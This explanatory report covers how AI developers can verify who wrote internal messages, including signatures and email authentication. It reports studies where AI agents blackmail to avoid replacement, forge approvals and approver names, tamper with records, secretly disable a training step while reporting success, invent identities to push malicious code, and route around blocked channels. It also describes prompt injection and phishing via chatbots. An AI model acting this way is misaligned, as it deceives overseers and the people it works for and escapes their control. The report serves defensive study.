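# Message integrity inside AI developers: verifying that people wrote the messages sent in their names

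## What message integrity means when AI agents share the workplace

Message integrity is the assurance that a message is unaltered and comes from the person named as its sender. In most offices, employees who see a colleague's name on a chat message assume without checking that the colleague wrote it. That assumption is less reliable at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because AI agents there now read and write in the same email, chat and ticket systems as the staff, sometimes through a staff member's own account. If such a company cannot check who wrote a message, a person or an agent could give an instruction in someone else's name, and whoever carried it out might never find out.

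### What an internal agent can read and write

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to work through a task in steps, such as searching, running code and posting a reply. An internal AI agent is one that the developer runs inside its own company. Internal agents can have access that outside customers never get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives the examples of reading the company's private code, writing experimental code and launching training runs (the long computations that produce a new model).

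Anthropic counted roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Pistillo and colleagues put the November figure at 5.7.

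Much of what these agents read is everyday workplace writing. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a tool that answers employees' questions about company data. Employees can ask it questions in the workplace chat system Slack, among other places. To interpret the data, it reads Slack messages, Google Docs and Notion pages where staff have recorded launches, outages and internal codenames. It works within the permissions of the employee asking, so it cannot query a table for them that they could not already open.

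Anthropic's equivalent works inside Slack, where staff type "@Claude" in a thread to give it a task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) credits the internal version with 65% of the product team's code. Administrators can connect it to code repositories, ticketing systems and data warehouses. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes an employee who asked it to find every sales representative who had requested a certain feature. The agent ran about 20 searches across Slack and returned a list covering some 24 customer accounts 26 minutes later. Part of that list came from a post by another internal assistant, so the employee was relying on a message from one agent that was partly based on a message from another.

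In a channel, this agent posts under its own name, and the example in Anthropic's *Claude Tag* shows an "APP" label beside it, so readers can see that software wrote the post. Other connections let an agent post under an employee's name. Slack runs a server through which outside AI programs can search a workspace, read whole channels and send messages to any type of conversation. These programs use a user token, a digital pass that Slack issues once an employee has agreed to connect the program to their account. The data-software company Redpanda offers its customers both arrangements: in its *Slack Managed MCP Server*, an agent can post through a shared bot token or through "each end-user's own Slack identity". With the second, the employee's name appears above the message even if an agent wrote it. Some connectors add a notice, such as one mentioned in the blog post *Honest labels for AI-assisted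 correspondence* (2026), which puts a visible "sent using" tag on messages that an agent has sent. But a reader can conclude very little from a missing tag unless every connector in the company adds one.

### One message among 200,000

Suppose a developer has 4,000 staff, and its email, chat and ticket systems carry 200,000 internal messages a day, or 50 for each employee. The company is imaginary and both figures are assumptions, although the first is close to life: VentureBeat has reported that OpenAI's data agent serves 4,000 employees. One morning a chat message appears under the name of a research lead:

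> The review is done, you can start the run.

The review is a safety check on a planned training run. The run will occupy a large share of the company's computers for weeks.

The lead's nine-word message conveys a kind of decision that developers still reserve for people. Pistillo and colleagues use "authorization" to mean approving decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong, and they give the approval of a costly training run as an example. They find that such decisions remain under human control for now, and OpenAI likewise reports that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. But the lead's decision has no effect until it reaches whoever launches the job, and here it is sent as a chat message.

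The message's reader may be an engineer, who then types the launch command, or an agent. One common use that Anthropic suggests for its Slack agent is following up until an approval arrives, so the agent may be waiting for roughly this kind of message. Messages can also change how an agent behaves from then on. Todorova describes a company lawyer who uses the agent to screen marketing material. The lawyer asked it in the channel to check certain facts itself in future, and it added her request to the standing instructions it follows in every later review.

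People and agents probably respond differently to forged messages. An engineer who gets one in her team lead's name might remember that the lead is on holiday, or notice that the lead never writes that way. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025), in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, argue that people can sometimes catch integrity failures, while autonomous systems may miss the warning signs and make the damage much worse. This is an argument rather than a measured result, and an agent that checks every message against a calendar could well do better than a tired engineer. Both need stronger evidence of who wrote a message than the name displayed on it.

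### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers try to protect the confidentiality, availability and integrity of information. In the definitions that the US standards agency NIST collects, confidentiality means that nobody discloses information to "unauthorized individuals, entities, or processes", and availability means that authorised users can reach and use information when they need it. For integrity, NIST uses the wording of US law, "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", which includes ensuring authenticity and non-repudiation. Authenticity means that the information comes from its apparent source, and non-repudiation means that the sender cannot credibly deny having sent it.

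Those last two terms matter for messages. Schneier and Ottenheimer define integrity as a guarantee that nobody modifies data without authorisation and that every transformation of it is verifiable, which is broad enough to include checksums and the undo button. This definition suits databases well, but a forged message may never have been modified. It was false when it was written, so only the part of integrity that concerns origin covers it.

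The three properties can come apart in a single message. NIST's standard FIPS 199 has US agencies rate the harm from losing each property separately, as limited, serious, or severe to catastrophic. By that scale the lead's message barely needs secrecy, since a rival who read it would learn that some run was about to begin. A forgery of it could commit weeks of computing to a model that nobody had reviewed. Encrypting the channel would deal with the rival and do nothing about a forger who already has an account inside it. (The think tank IAPS complains in IAPS's *AI Integrity*, writing about AI models and not messages, that integrity "receives insufficient attention".)

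### Four questions about any message

"Is this message genuine?" runs together several questions that need different evidence:

- Is it unaltered? The words on the reader's screen should be the words that left the sender.
- Which account, device or key sent it? Evidence on this point is called origin authentication.
- Who composed it, or read it and adopted it as their own? This is authorship.
- Did that person have the authority to give the instruction or approval?

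Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. Suppose someone inside the company changes the name and photograph on their own chat account to match the research lead's, then posts the nine-word message. It arrives exactly as typed, but not from the research lead's account.

Now suppose the account is hers, and she has connected an agent to it to post progress notes for her. The agent finds a document titled "Review, final version", infers that the review is over, and tells the engineer to go ahead. She learns of the message only later. The platform's record correctly names her account, as it would if a colleague had sent the message from her unlocked laptop.

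Or she typed every word herself, but under the company's rules only a safety committee can approve large runs, and she is not on it. The engineer still has no valid approval, even though nobody was impersonated.

Authorship is the awkward one of the four, because people have always sent words they did not choose. *Honest labels for AI-assisted correspondence* describes offices where trained staff drafted letters for an executive with no disclaimer. The executive set the direction, the staff answered for the message they sent, and everyone treated this as ordinary delegation. Those letters were not forgeries, and neither is a message that an agent drafts and the lead reads, approves and sends, because she has adopted it. A message she never saw is different, even if it is word for word what she would have written, but the two can look identical afterwards. Slack's server has separate functions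 for drafting a message for the user to preview and for sending one, and the user's formal consent covers the program as a whole. Whether she sees each message before it goes out depends on how someone has set up the AI program.

Message integrity does not protect against honest mistakes, and none of the four questions would catch one. The lead may write the message herself, with full authority, but have confused two reviews.

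### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Cryptography offers three basic tools for the questions about alteration and origin.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same message always gives the same hash, and changing "can" to "can't" gives a completely different one. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to find two messages with the same hash. A reader who knows the original hash can hash the message that arrived and compare the two values. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who rewrites the message can also replace the hash beside it. The comparison is therefore useful only if the original hash reached the reader through a channel the attacker could not alter.

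A message authentication code, or MAC, closes that gap with a secret key *k* that sender and receiver share. The sender computes a tag, *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), and sends it with the message. The receiver recomputes the tag from the message that arrived and checks that the two tags match. An attacker without *k* cannot produce the right tag for a changed message. MACs are quick to compute, so they are practical for heavy traffic between computers.

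A digital signature uses two keys in place of one. The private key stays with the signer, and the signer can give the public key to everybody, because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. If the research lead signs her message, the steps in a typical scheme are these:

1. Her device computes the hash of the message, *h* = *H*(*m*).
2. It combines the hash with her private key to produce a signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *h*), and sends *m* and *s* together.
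3. The reader's device hashes the message that arrived, without relying on any hash that came with it.
4. It runs Verify(public key, hash, *s*), which returns "accept" only if the matching private key produced *s* for that same hash.

If one letter of the message has changed, the hash in step 3 is different and the check fails. It also fails if somebody signed with another key.

MACs and signatures both let the engineer detect a forgery by an outsider, but only a signature helps him convince someone else that the lead wrote the message. Say that he starts the run, it goes badly, and an auditor asks who approved it. The engineer produces the message with a valid MAC, and the lead denies having sent it. He has good reason to believe that she did, because only the two of them hold the key and he knows that he didn't write the message. But the auditor can't rule out that he invented the approval,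 since he could compute any tag that the lead could. If a team of twelve shares the key, even the engineer can tell only that one of the other eleven made the tag.

Signatures provide the technical basis for non-repudiation. The engineer holds only the public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. He can give the message, the signature and the public key to the auditor, who can repeat steps 3 and 4 without needing a secret. A valid result shows that someone able to use the lead's private key signed exactly those words, and it rules out the engineer unless he had obtained that key.

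The auditor still needs a reliable record that the public key belongs to the lead. The check shows only which key signed a message, so an agent that can use the lead's private key can produce signatures as valid as her own.

The signature also covers only what is in the message. "The review is done, you can start the run" doesn't identify the review, the run or the date. If the lead signed it in March, someone could paste the message and its signature under a different run in June, and the check would still return "accept". To prevent that, she would have to include the run's name and the date in the text before signing it.

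## How a false message could arise inside an AI developer, and what it could change

A message is false if the person named on it neither wrote it nor adopted it as their own. The research lead's go-ahead could be false even if nobody broke a signature scheme. This could happen in at least five ways, one of which involves no wrongdoing.

### Five routes to a false message

An agent that can write through the lead's account may send a false message by mistake, as it did when it took a document's title to mean that the review was over. It may also send one because it followed an instruction hidden in a web page it was reading (prompt injection), or because it is pursuing an aim the lead doesn't share. In each case, the engineer who gets the message sees the lead's name.

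Someone may steal a credential. Anyone who holds a person's password or login token can write as that person until somebody cancels it. The same is true of a delegated credential, which lets software act through a person's account. The thief could be a criminal, a colleague, or an AI agent that came across a token in a file.

Somebody can falsify the record of a decision after it is made. For example, the lead might have written a genuine message that said "not yet", and somebody might later have edited it or typed her name into the "approved by" field of a ticket. The false version doesn't have to be sent to anyone. It stays in the system until an engineer or an agent looks up what she decided.

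An outsider may impersonate someone at the company by using their own account with a similar name or address. Criminals have long used emails in an executive's name to get finance departments to pay them. This requires no access to the company's systems and works when the recipient relies on the displayed name.

In the innocent route, the lead asks an AI model to answer her messages, glances at the drafts and sends them, including one that says the review is done. The company can fairly hold her responsible because she sent it, but the engineer will wrongly take it as a sign that she checked. This is probably the most common of the five by a wide margin, and it is hard to detect because the account, the device and the person are all the right ones.

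### What a false message could change

A forged approval for a training run would waste a lot of money, but probably not for long, because the lead would notice a run of that size and ask who had started it. Forged approvals for less noticeable changes are more worrying. For example, an administrator could be tricked into giving an agent access to another code repository, a change that takes seconds and could go unnoticed for months.

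A forged message could raise a false safety warning or withdraw a real one. A false warning that holds up a release wastes a few days, and a string of them would teach staff to ignore the real ones. A forged withdrawal is worse because it can end the investigation of a real problem. If a message in an evaluator's name attributes an alarming result to a bug in the test, people stop looking at the result and have no particular reason to start again.

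When a company suspects a break-in, or thinks that one of its AI agents is misbehaving, a few people tell everyone else what to switch off and what to leave running. They are in a hurry and may be coordinating in a chat system that the intruder can also use. A false message that the incident is contained and staff can stand down could halt the response for hours while the intruder still has access.

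A message can also be evidence against its supposed author. Suppose a forger writes a post in the lead's name offering unreleased results to a rival, and the company finds it and suspends her. She loses her say over training runs, and the forger didn't have to trick anyone into running a command. An employee who really did leak can also claim that an agent wrote the post. A company that can't check who wrote a message will struggle to clear the lead or prove that the leaker is guilty.

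False messages may spread furthest when they are instructions to agents. Anthropic's Slack agent added a lawyer's request to its standing instructions for all later reviews. A false request added in the same way would affect each of those reviews without any person rereading it. An agent may also pass the result to other agents in its own words, without naming the original sender.

The most harmful forgeries are probably the ones that stop something from happening, because a dropped warning or an early stand-down leaves no event for anyone to notice. Recovering from a forgery would also be slow. Graves (2026) argues in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that after a model has distorted an intelligence agency's analysis, the agency must still work out which judgments to reopen, even once the model is fixed. A developer that discovered one forged safety message would likewise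 have to review every decision that relied on it.

### Agents in simulated companies

Most of the evidence about what agents might do with a company's messages comes from simulations. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes the best-known one, a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of "Alex", an agent overseeing email at a fictional company. Alex could read everybody's mail and send its own without approval. In the main test, the researchers instructed it to serve American interests. Alex then learned from the emails that the company was moving away from that goal, and that a new executive called Kyle would replace Alex that day with a model that shared the company's new direction. The emails also showed that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers wrote the emails to make milder responses look hopeless. For example, Alex could not reach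 the chief executive or the rest of the board.

The researchers ran each model through this scenario 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%, while Llama 4 Maverick never did with that prompt. When the researchers removed both the threat to Alex and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

The threatening email in Anthropic's published blackmail demonstration was signed by its real sender, "Alex", so even a perfect check on authorship would have let it through. Two less famous results are more relevant here because in these, an agent evidently either wrote a false message or was deceived by one. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 sent Kyle's wife a message disguised as an automated alert from a "Security System", citing a company policy that did not exist. In a second scenario, models with a goal that conflicted with the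 company's received an email, apparently from a rival firm, asking for confidential blueprints. Every model sent the blueprints at least some of the time, with no specific evidence that the email was genuine.

These rates come from a contrived situation and from models that developers have since replaced. When the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that the situation was a test. Graves reports that Anthropic put the later Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate at "near zero". Some of that improvement may come from the model recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which suppressing the model's internal signs of that recognition raised the rate from 0% to about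 7%.

Lynch and colleagues also put newer models into simulated workplaces, where another AI system played the people, and searched the transcripts for failures. Two of the failures were forgeries or close to it. In the first, a manager boarding a flight asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to make the company harder to breach. The model deployed security procedures that nobody had authorised, entered the manager's name as the approver and tried to create an authorisation trail afterwards. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash was working on a travelling startup founder's laptop when the company's lawyer sent him an angry message about a notice to investors. The model replied from his Slack account, asking her to hold off on calling outside counsel until he landed.

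Each of those is a single transcript, so they don't show how often a model would do it. The researchers did count how often models tampered with records in the founder's scenario, in which he had paid himself $35,000 out of a company he was winding up and wanted the traces gone. Over 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 created or changed a record that could hide the evidence all 20 times, GPT-5.5 did so 13 times, Claude Opus 4.8 once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. The founder asked for the changes, so this is mostly obedience rather than scheming, but an auditor who later relied on the file would be just as badly misled. The researchers were looking for failures and revised the scenario as they went, more with some models than others, so the counts are a poor guide to how often this would happen in real offices or to which model is safest.

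### A test that reached real people

The clearest case outside a simulation comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a hacking challenge that AISI staff ran 122 times with seven models. The staff had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Agents in 10 of the runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

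In the worst sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used their accounts to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found them and reused the accounts it had left behind. (Agents left one another messages on a board in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, too.)

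The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm. AISI acknowledges that its own faulty prompt led the agent, in a number of runs, to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, and AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that the people were real. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort, so the rate of 10 runs in 122 should not be applied to other settings. OpenAI responded that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use" (quoted from the Guardian in Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test*, 2026). That should reassure the public more than OpenAI's own staff, because developers run tests of this kind on their own premises.

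In the incident, an agent that had not been instructed to deceive used false identities to obtain an approval and then altered the record. But the people it impersonated did not exist. Inventing a GitHub user requires only a new account, while posing as a particular colleague on a company's chat system usually requires that colleague's credentials or a careless reader. Neither AISI's case nor the simulations show an agent forging a named colleague's message inside a working AI developer, so concluding that one could do so is still an extrapolation, though not a large one.

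### The insider argument

Some researchers argue that organisations should prepare for AI systems as they already prepare for disloyal staff. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) use "insider" for someone whom an organisation trusts with access and who abuses that trust in ways that could do harm, and they point out that the definition also fits an AI system. They propose describing AI insiders by the features that security staff use for human ones, including how deliberate the behaviour is, how well hidden it is, and whether somebody outside is directing it. Outside direction matters for false messages because an agent that forges an approval after reading a planted instruction needs a different remedy from one that does so unprompted, even though the engineer would receive the same message from either.

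Martin and Mercer's list of known cases is short and rather weak. It includes a robot that coaxed twelve others away from their stations and a model that traded on an inside tip in a test, and they accept that such cases can be explained without any intent to deceive. They are more convincing when they warn that a model that is right nearly all the time may earn so much trust that one very damaging lie goes unnoticed.

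Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum to the US government. They describe insider risk as authorised access combined with damaging actions, whether or not the insider meant harm. AI models now have such access, including on classified networks, and have taken damaging actions in tests. Most existing rules define an insider as a person, so programmes built on them may overlook software. Pistillo and colleagues concede that a model may not behave in deployment as it does in adversarial tests. They also call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind, which seems wrong for messages. A human insider normally writes from one account, while an agent that serves a whole company may be able to write from hundreds.

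The paper that deals most directly with AI developers is Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*. By a misaligned system they mean one that pursues goals contrary to those of its developers or users, and they argue that such a system, running inside the company that built it, would probably try to manipulate the staff. Their argument has three steps:

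1. The system is likely to try. Models have already deceived people strategically in experiments, and staff are often the weakest part of a company's security.
2. Without specific defences, it is likely to succeed. Models can match people at persuasion in some settings, larger models do better than smaller ones, and a model can keep at it across many employees without getting tired.
3. Success could be catastrophic. An employee might hand over the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or the company might slowly come to see its safety rules as an obstacle.

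The second step is the most open to doubt. It rests on results such as GPT-4 doing better than people in 64% of structured debates, and a chatbot reducing belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. Neither result is much like talking a security engineer out of a procedure she follows every week. Dassanayake and colleagues accept that the models of 2025 probably could not sustain a campaign in the real world. By the summer of 2026, one of AISI's agents had sustained something like one for several days. It failed, but AISI says that in several cases it failed only narrowly, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

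The paper proposes that developers should explicitly cover manipulation in their safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A developer could argue that its model is unable to manipulate staff, that its controls would stop an attempt, or that the model would not try. Checks on who wrote a message would count as controls.

### Why the wording proves little

People often trust a message because it sounds like the person who sent it. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested how much readers allow for the possibility that AI wrote a message. They showed 647 Americans emails in four imagined situations, some personal and some professional, and asked for their impressions of the sender. One group knew that the sender had written the email, and another knew that AI had generated it. A third knew only that it could be either, and the fourth was told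 nothing about who or what wrote it, as in ordinary life.

Zhu and Molnar use a simple model of how an uncertain reader ought to judge. Let *H* be the average rating of a sender when readers know that a human wrote the message, *A* the rating when they know that AI did, and *p* the probability that an uncertain reader gives to AI. Then the uncertain reader's rating should be

*U* = (1 − *p*)*H* + *pA*, which gives *p* = (*H* − *U*) / (*H* − *A*).

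Readers who knew about the AI rated the sender much lower, so *H* was well above *A*. Readers given no information gave ratings almost the same as *H*, which puts *p* close to zero. They rated the sender as if AI could not have written the message, even though 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

Molnar's article in The Conversation describes two experiments with more than 1,300 participants in total. People who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious by default than people who never used it. The participants were judging characters in hypothetical scenarios, and an engineer deciding whether to launch a training run, with weeks of computing at stake, might read more sceptically. But the engineer would first have to consider that the sender might not have written the message, and most participants apparently did not consider this.

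Suspicious readers may not do much better. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 251 judges make 1,999 comparisons between pairs of short opinion pieces, choosing each time the one "written by a human". All 21 writers had the same chatbot, so the study did not test whether judges could tell people from machines. The two groups of writers differed only in that Tabach had warned one that a detection tool would scan their work. The judges chose the warned group's pieces 54% of the time and the other group's 46%. Tabach's significance test treats all 1,999 choices as independent, although they came from 251 judges looking at 41 documents, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

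Most writers in the study pasted at least one of the chatbot's answers nearly word for word. They may have read the answers first, and nothing depended on the essays, but this is consistent with a busy person sending a draft unedited. One writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose that writer's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Readers may therefore have some ability to recognise a distinctive human voice, at least over a few hundred words.

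An agent inside a company could remove that advantage by copying the lead's writing style. It may have years of the lead's Slack messages to imitate, unlike a chatbot in an experiment. A short message also gives the agent few chances to get the style wrong. Tabach notes that one standard measure of vocabulary is reliable on texts as short as 50 words, but the lead's go-ahead has only nine words.

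Detection software is limited by the same shortage of material. Zhu and Molnar, summarising earlier research, conclude that neither algorithms nor rules of thumb can reliably determine whether AI helped to write a message, and that mixtures of human and AI text are especially difficult. Even a very good detector, one that wrongly flags only 1% of human-written messages, would flag 2,000 of the imaginary developer's 200,000 messages a day if people wrote them all. Checking those at five minutes each would take about 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 people.

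If there are also 20 forged messages and the detector catches 18 of them, the security team has 2,018 flagged messages, fewer than 1% of which are forgeries. To reduce false alarms to 20 a day, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than one in 10,000 human-written messages.

Even that detector would not show whether the lead had approved a message. It would flag one that she drafted with AI, read carefully and approved, but pass one that a colleague typed by hand on the lead's unlocked laptop.

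### Planted evidence

People disagree most about whether the disciplinary case is worth preparing for. Suppose the post in the research lead's name, offering results to a rival, was planted. One view is that preparation would come too late to matter. On this view, a model that could frame an employee so skilfully that the company needed a special process to find out would already be badly misaligned, highly capable and moving freely through the company's systems, so guardrails would not achieve much.

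The opposing view is that capability comes in degrees. The first model able to do enormous harm will probably not succeed every time, so a safeguard that lowers its chances or delays it is worth having. A much weaker agent could send an offensive email from someone's account or make a foolish purchase on her company card, and either might be enough to frame her. The agent's reason might be petty. Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident in which a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

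The second view is more convincing. Gemini 3.1 Pro has already put a false approver's name on a record in a simulation, and that model is not unstoppable. Human colleagues with a grudge can plant evidence too. The first view is right about the extreme case, since an agent that controls the lead's laptop and can also rewrite the company's logs would defeat most checks on messages. But an agent could be much less capable than that and still do harm.

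People also disagree about whether an accused employee needs a formal process. At an AI developer, she could probably go to the safety team, who know that agents do strange things and would look into it. But human resources departments built their procedures around legal liability and human misconduct, and they can dismiss people on less than certain proof. Requiring an independent check on the origin of any message the company uses as evidence would take little effort, and she would then not have to depend on having friends on the safety team.

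### Persuasion without forgery

One objection is that a capable AI system has no need to forge messages, because it can ask for what it wants under its own name and argue well. Dassanayake and colleagues divide manipulation into incentives (bribes and threats), persuasion and deception, and using a false sender's name is one form of deception. A message can also be deceptive when its stated sender did write it. In another of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled the key step of a training run it had objected to, then posted a summary under its own name saying the run had completed successfully.

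In a detailed example of persuasion from the same researchers, Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a fictional team at Anthropic. Atlas found an old test result suggesting the company was about to publish a misleading safety claim. It told the team and then the leadership, who said they had seen the files and were confident in the claim. After the launch, Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. A channel shared with other companies did not accept posts from AI assistants. So Atlas turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who was already uneasy. It gave her the evidence, kept her up to date, told her several times she did not have to act, and helped her word an innocent-looking question, which she posted.

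A check on authorship would not have stopped this, because Jenny had agreed to every word and sent the message from her own account. The objection is therefore correct that message integrity does not prevent persuasion, and a developer worried about cases like Atlas needs other defences. But Atlas turned to Jenny only after its direct attempts had failed, partly because the channel distinguished between people and software. It then had to persuade someone who was afraid of losing her job and could have refused at any point. If Atlas had been able to use her account, it would not have needed to persuade her.

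## Email: what domain checks and personal signatures prove

The research lead could send her go-ahead by email instead of chat. Mail servers across the internet automatically check whether a message came from the domain in the sender's address (the part after the @). These checks could show that her email came from the company's domain, but not which employee sent it. A digital signature made with her own key could distinguish her from other employees, though few people use one.

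### From the lead's outbox to the engineer's inbox

Say the imaginary developer owns the domain lab.example and the lead writes from lead@lab.example. Her mail program logs in to the company's outgoing server and hands over the message, and a separate server receives it for the engineer. (If one system holds both mailboxes, the message may never leave it, and her login may be the only check that anyone makes.)

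Every email has two sender addresses. Servers use one, the envelope address, to pass the message along and to report failed deliveries. The reader sees the other in the "From" line. The basic email protocols let a sender put anything in either.

Servers check the envelope address with the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), which Kitterman sets out in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (2014). The company uses the domain name system (DNS), the public directory where computers look up domains, to list the servers that may send mail for lab.example. When a server tries to deliver the lead's message, the receiving server checks that the delivering server is on the list for the envelope's domain. A stranger who puts lab.example on the envelope will fail this check. But he can put his own domain there, publish a list for it and pass, while the From line still shows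 the lead's address.

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a digital signature, made with a key that belongs to the domain:

1. The company publishes a public key in DNS and keeps the private key on its outgoing server.
2. That server hashes the body of the lead's message, then signs the hash together with some of the header lines, including From.
3. It attaches the signature and the name of the signing domain to the message.
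4. The receiving server fetches the public key from that domain's DNS records and verifies the signature.

A valid DKIM signature means that a server holding the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. It doesn't identify the author. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) describes signing as a way for a domain's owner to claim "some responsibility" for a message, and it separates the signer's identity from the purported author's. A stranger can also sign a message with his own domain's key, whatever the From line shows.

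A third check, DMARC, connects both results to the address that the reader sees. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, revised it in May 2026 and moved it onto its formal standards track, as *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports. Under the new text, Herr and Levine's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the receiving server works like this:

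1. It takes the domain from the From line, here lab.example.
2. It looks in DNS for a DMARC record that the company has published. If there is none, the check stops.
3. It notes which domain passed SPF and which domains have valid DKIM signatures on the message.
4. It compares those domains with the one in the From line. "Strict" matching requires them to be identical. Under "relaxed" matching, which nearly all domain owners use, mail.lab.example counts as a match for lab.example.
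5. If at least one matches, the message passes. If none does, the server decides what to do with it, taking into account the preference in the company's record: "none", "quarantine" or "reject".

The lead's message passes on both counts. The stranger's fails, because his SPF and DKIM results are for his own domain.

Herr and Levine point out that under relaxed matching, anyone who controls the DNS records of a single subdomain can send mail that passes the check for the whole organisation. An agent with permission to edit those records for one test website could therefore send email as the research lead or the chief executive. Strict matching would prevent this.

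### What a pass leaves open

The table gives the DMARC result for the real go-ahead and for four forgeries.

| Who sends the go-ahead | Address in the From line | DMARC result |
|---|---|---|
| The lead | lead@lab.example | Pass |
| An outsider using her exact address | lead@lab.example | Fail |
| An outsider who has registered a similar domain | lead@lab-mail.example | Pass, for lab-mail.example |
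| Someone misusing a payroll system that may send mail for the company | lead@lab.example | Pass |
| An agent with access to her mailbox | lead@lab.example | Pass |

DMARC stops a stranger from forging the lead's address at the company's own domain. Its designers left similar-looking domains out of its scope, along with false display names, where the stranger puts the lead's name above his own address. Companies can deal with both fairly cheaply by having the incoming server label all outside mail as external.

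The payroll system's mail passes the domain checks because they ignore the part of the address before the @. *SoK: Why Johnny Can't Fix PGP Standardization* (2020) gives the example of two Gmail users, where a message that replaces bob@gmail.com with eve@gmail.com would still satisfy DKIM. Inside a company, only the outgoing server's rules stop one employee, or one piece of software, from sending under another's address. Companies often have many systems that send mail in their name, and Herr and Levine expect a domain's owner to overlook some at first. DMARC helps because receiving servers can send the owner regular reports of who is using the domain. These reports would not reveal an agent in the lead's mailbox, because its messages leave through the same server as hers.

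That agent doesn't have to fake anything, because it logs in with a delegated credential, much as her mail program does, and the company's server signs what it sends. The three checks exist to stop outsiders from using a domain without permission, so they are working as intended when they pass the agent's message.

*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) recounts De Ceukelaire's talk at the security conference DEF CON. In one case, he got a company's chatbot to send a phishing email (one meant to trick its reader) from the company's real support address. The domain checks should pass such a message because it leaves through the company's own mail system. He also showed how to make a victim's mail system send a company's agent a technically valid email containing an instruction the victim had never written.

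The research earned more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting flaws within a few weekends. But it wasn't a survey, and the article gives no count of the chatbots that resisted. Internal agents also get most of their messages from staff, unlike customer-service bots, which take messages from strangers all day. They still read web pages and outside email, though, so they could probably be misled in similar ways.

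### Forwarding, and the planned successor to DKIM

Genuine messages sometimes fail the domain checks, usually because of forwarding. If the lead writes to a mailing list run by an outside service, the engineer receives the message from a server that isn't on the company's SPF list. Her DKIM signature survives plain forwarding but breaks if the list adds a footer to the text. Herr and Levine therefore advise against publishing "reject" for domains whose users post to such lists, and they forbid receivers to reject a message solely because of that policy. They admit that few receivers take this care and that their advice is unlikely to change this.

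Mailing-list software has adapted by changing the From line, often to the list's own address. The message then passes the domain check, but the engineer loses the only line that named the lead's account.

The IETF is working on a replacement, DKIM2, which Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026) describe in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, a draft dated 1 November 2026. Every system that forwards a message would add its own signature. A system that changed the text would also attach instructions for reversing the change, so the engineer's server could remove the list's footer and verify the original signature. The signatures would also cover the time and the envelope addresses, so a receiver could detect a message that someone had captured and re-sent to other people. Each signature would still belong to a domain, so an agent writing from the lead's mailbox would get a complete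 and valid chain of signatures.

### Signatures made with a person's own key

Two standards from the 1990s, S/MIME and OpenPGP, let the lead sign with her own private key rather than the company server's. They differ mainly in how the engineer learns which public key is hers.

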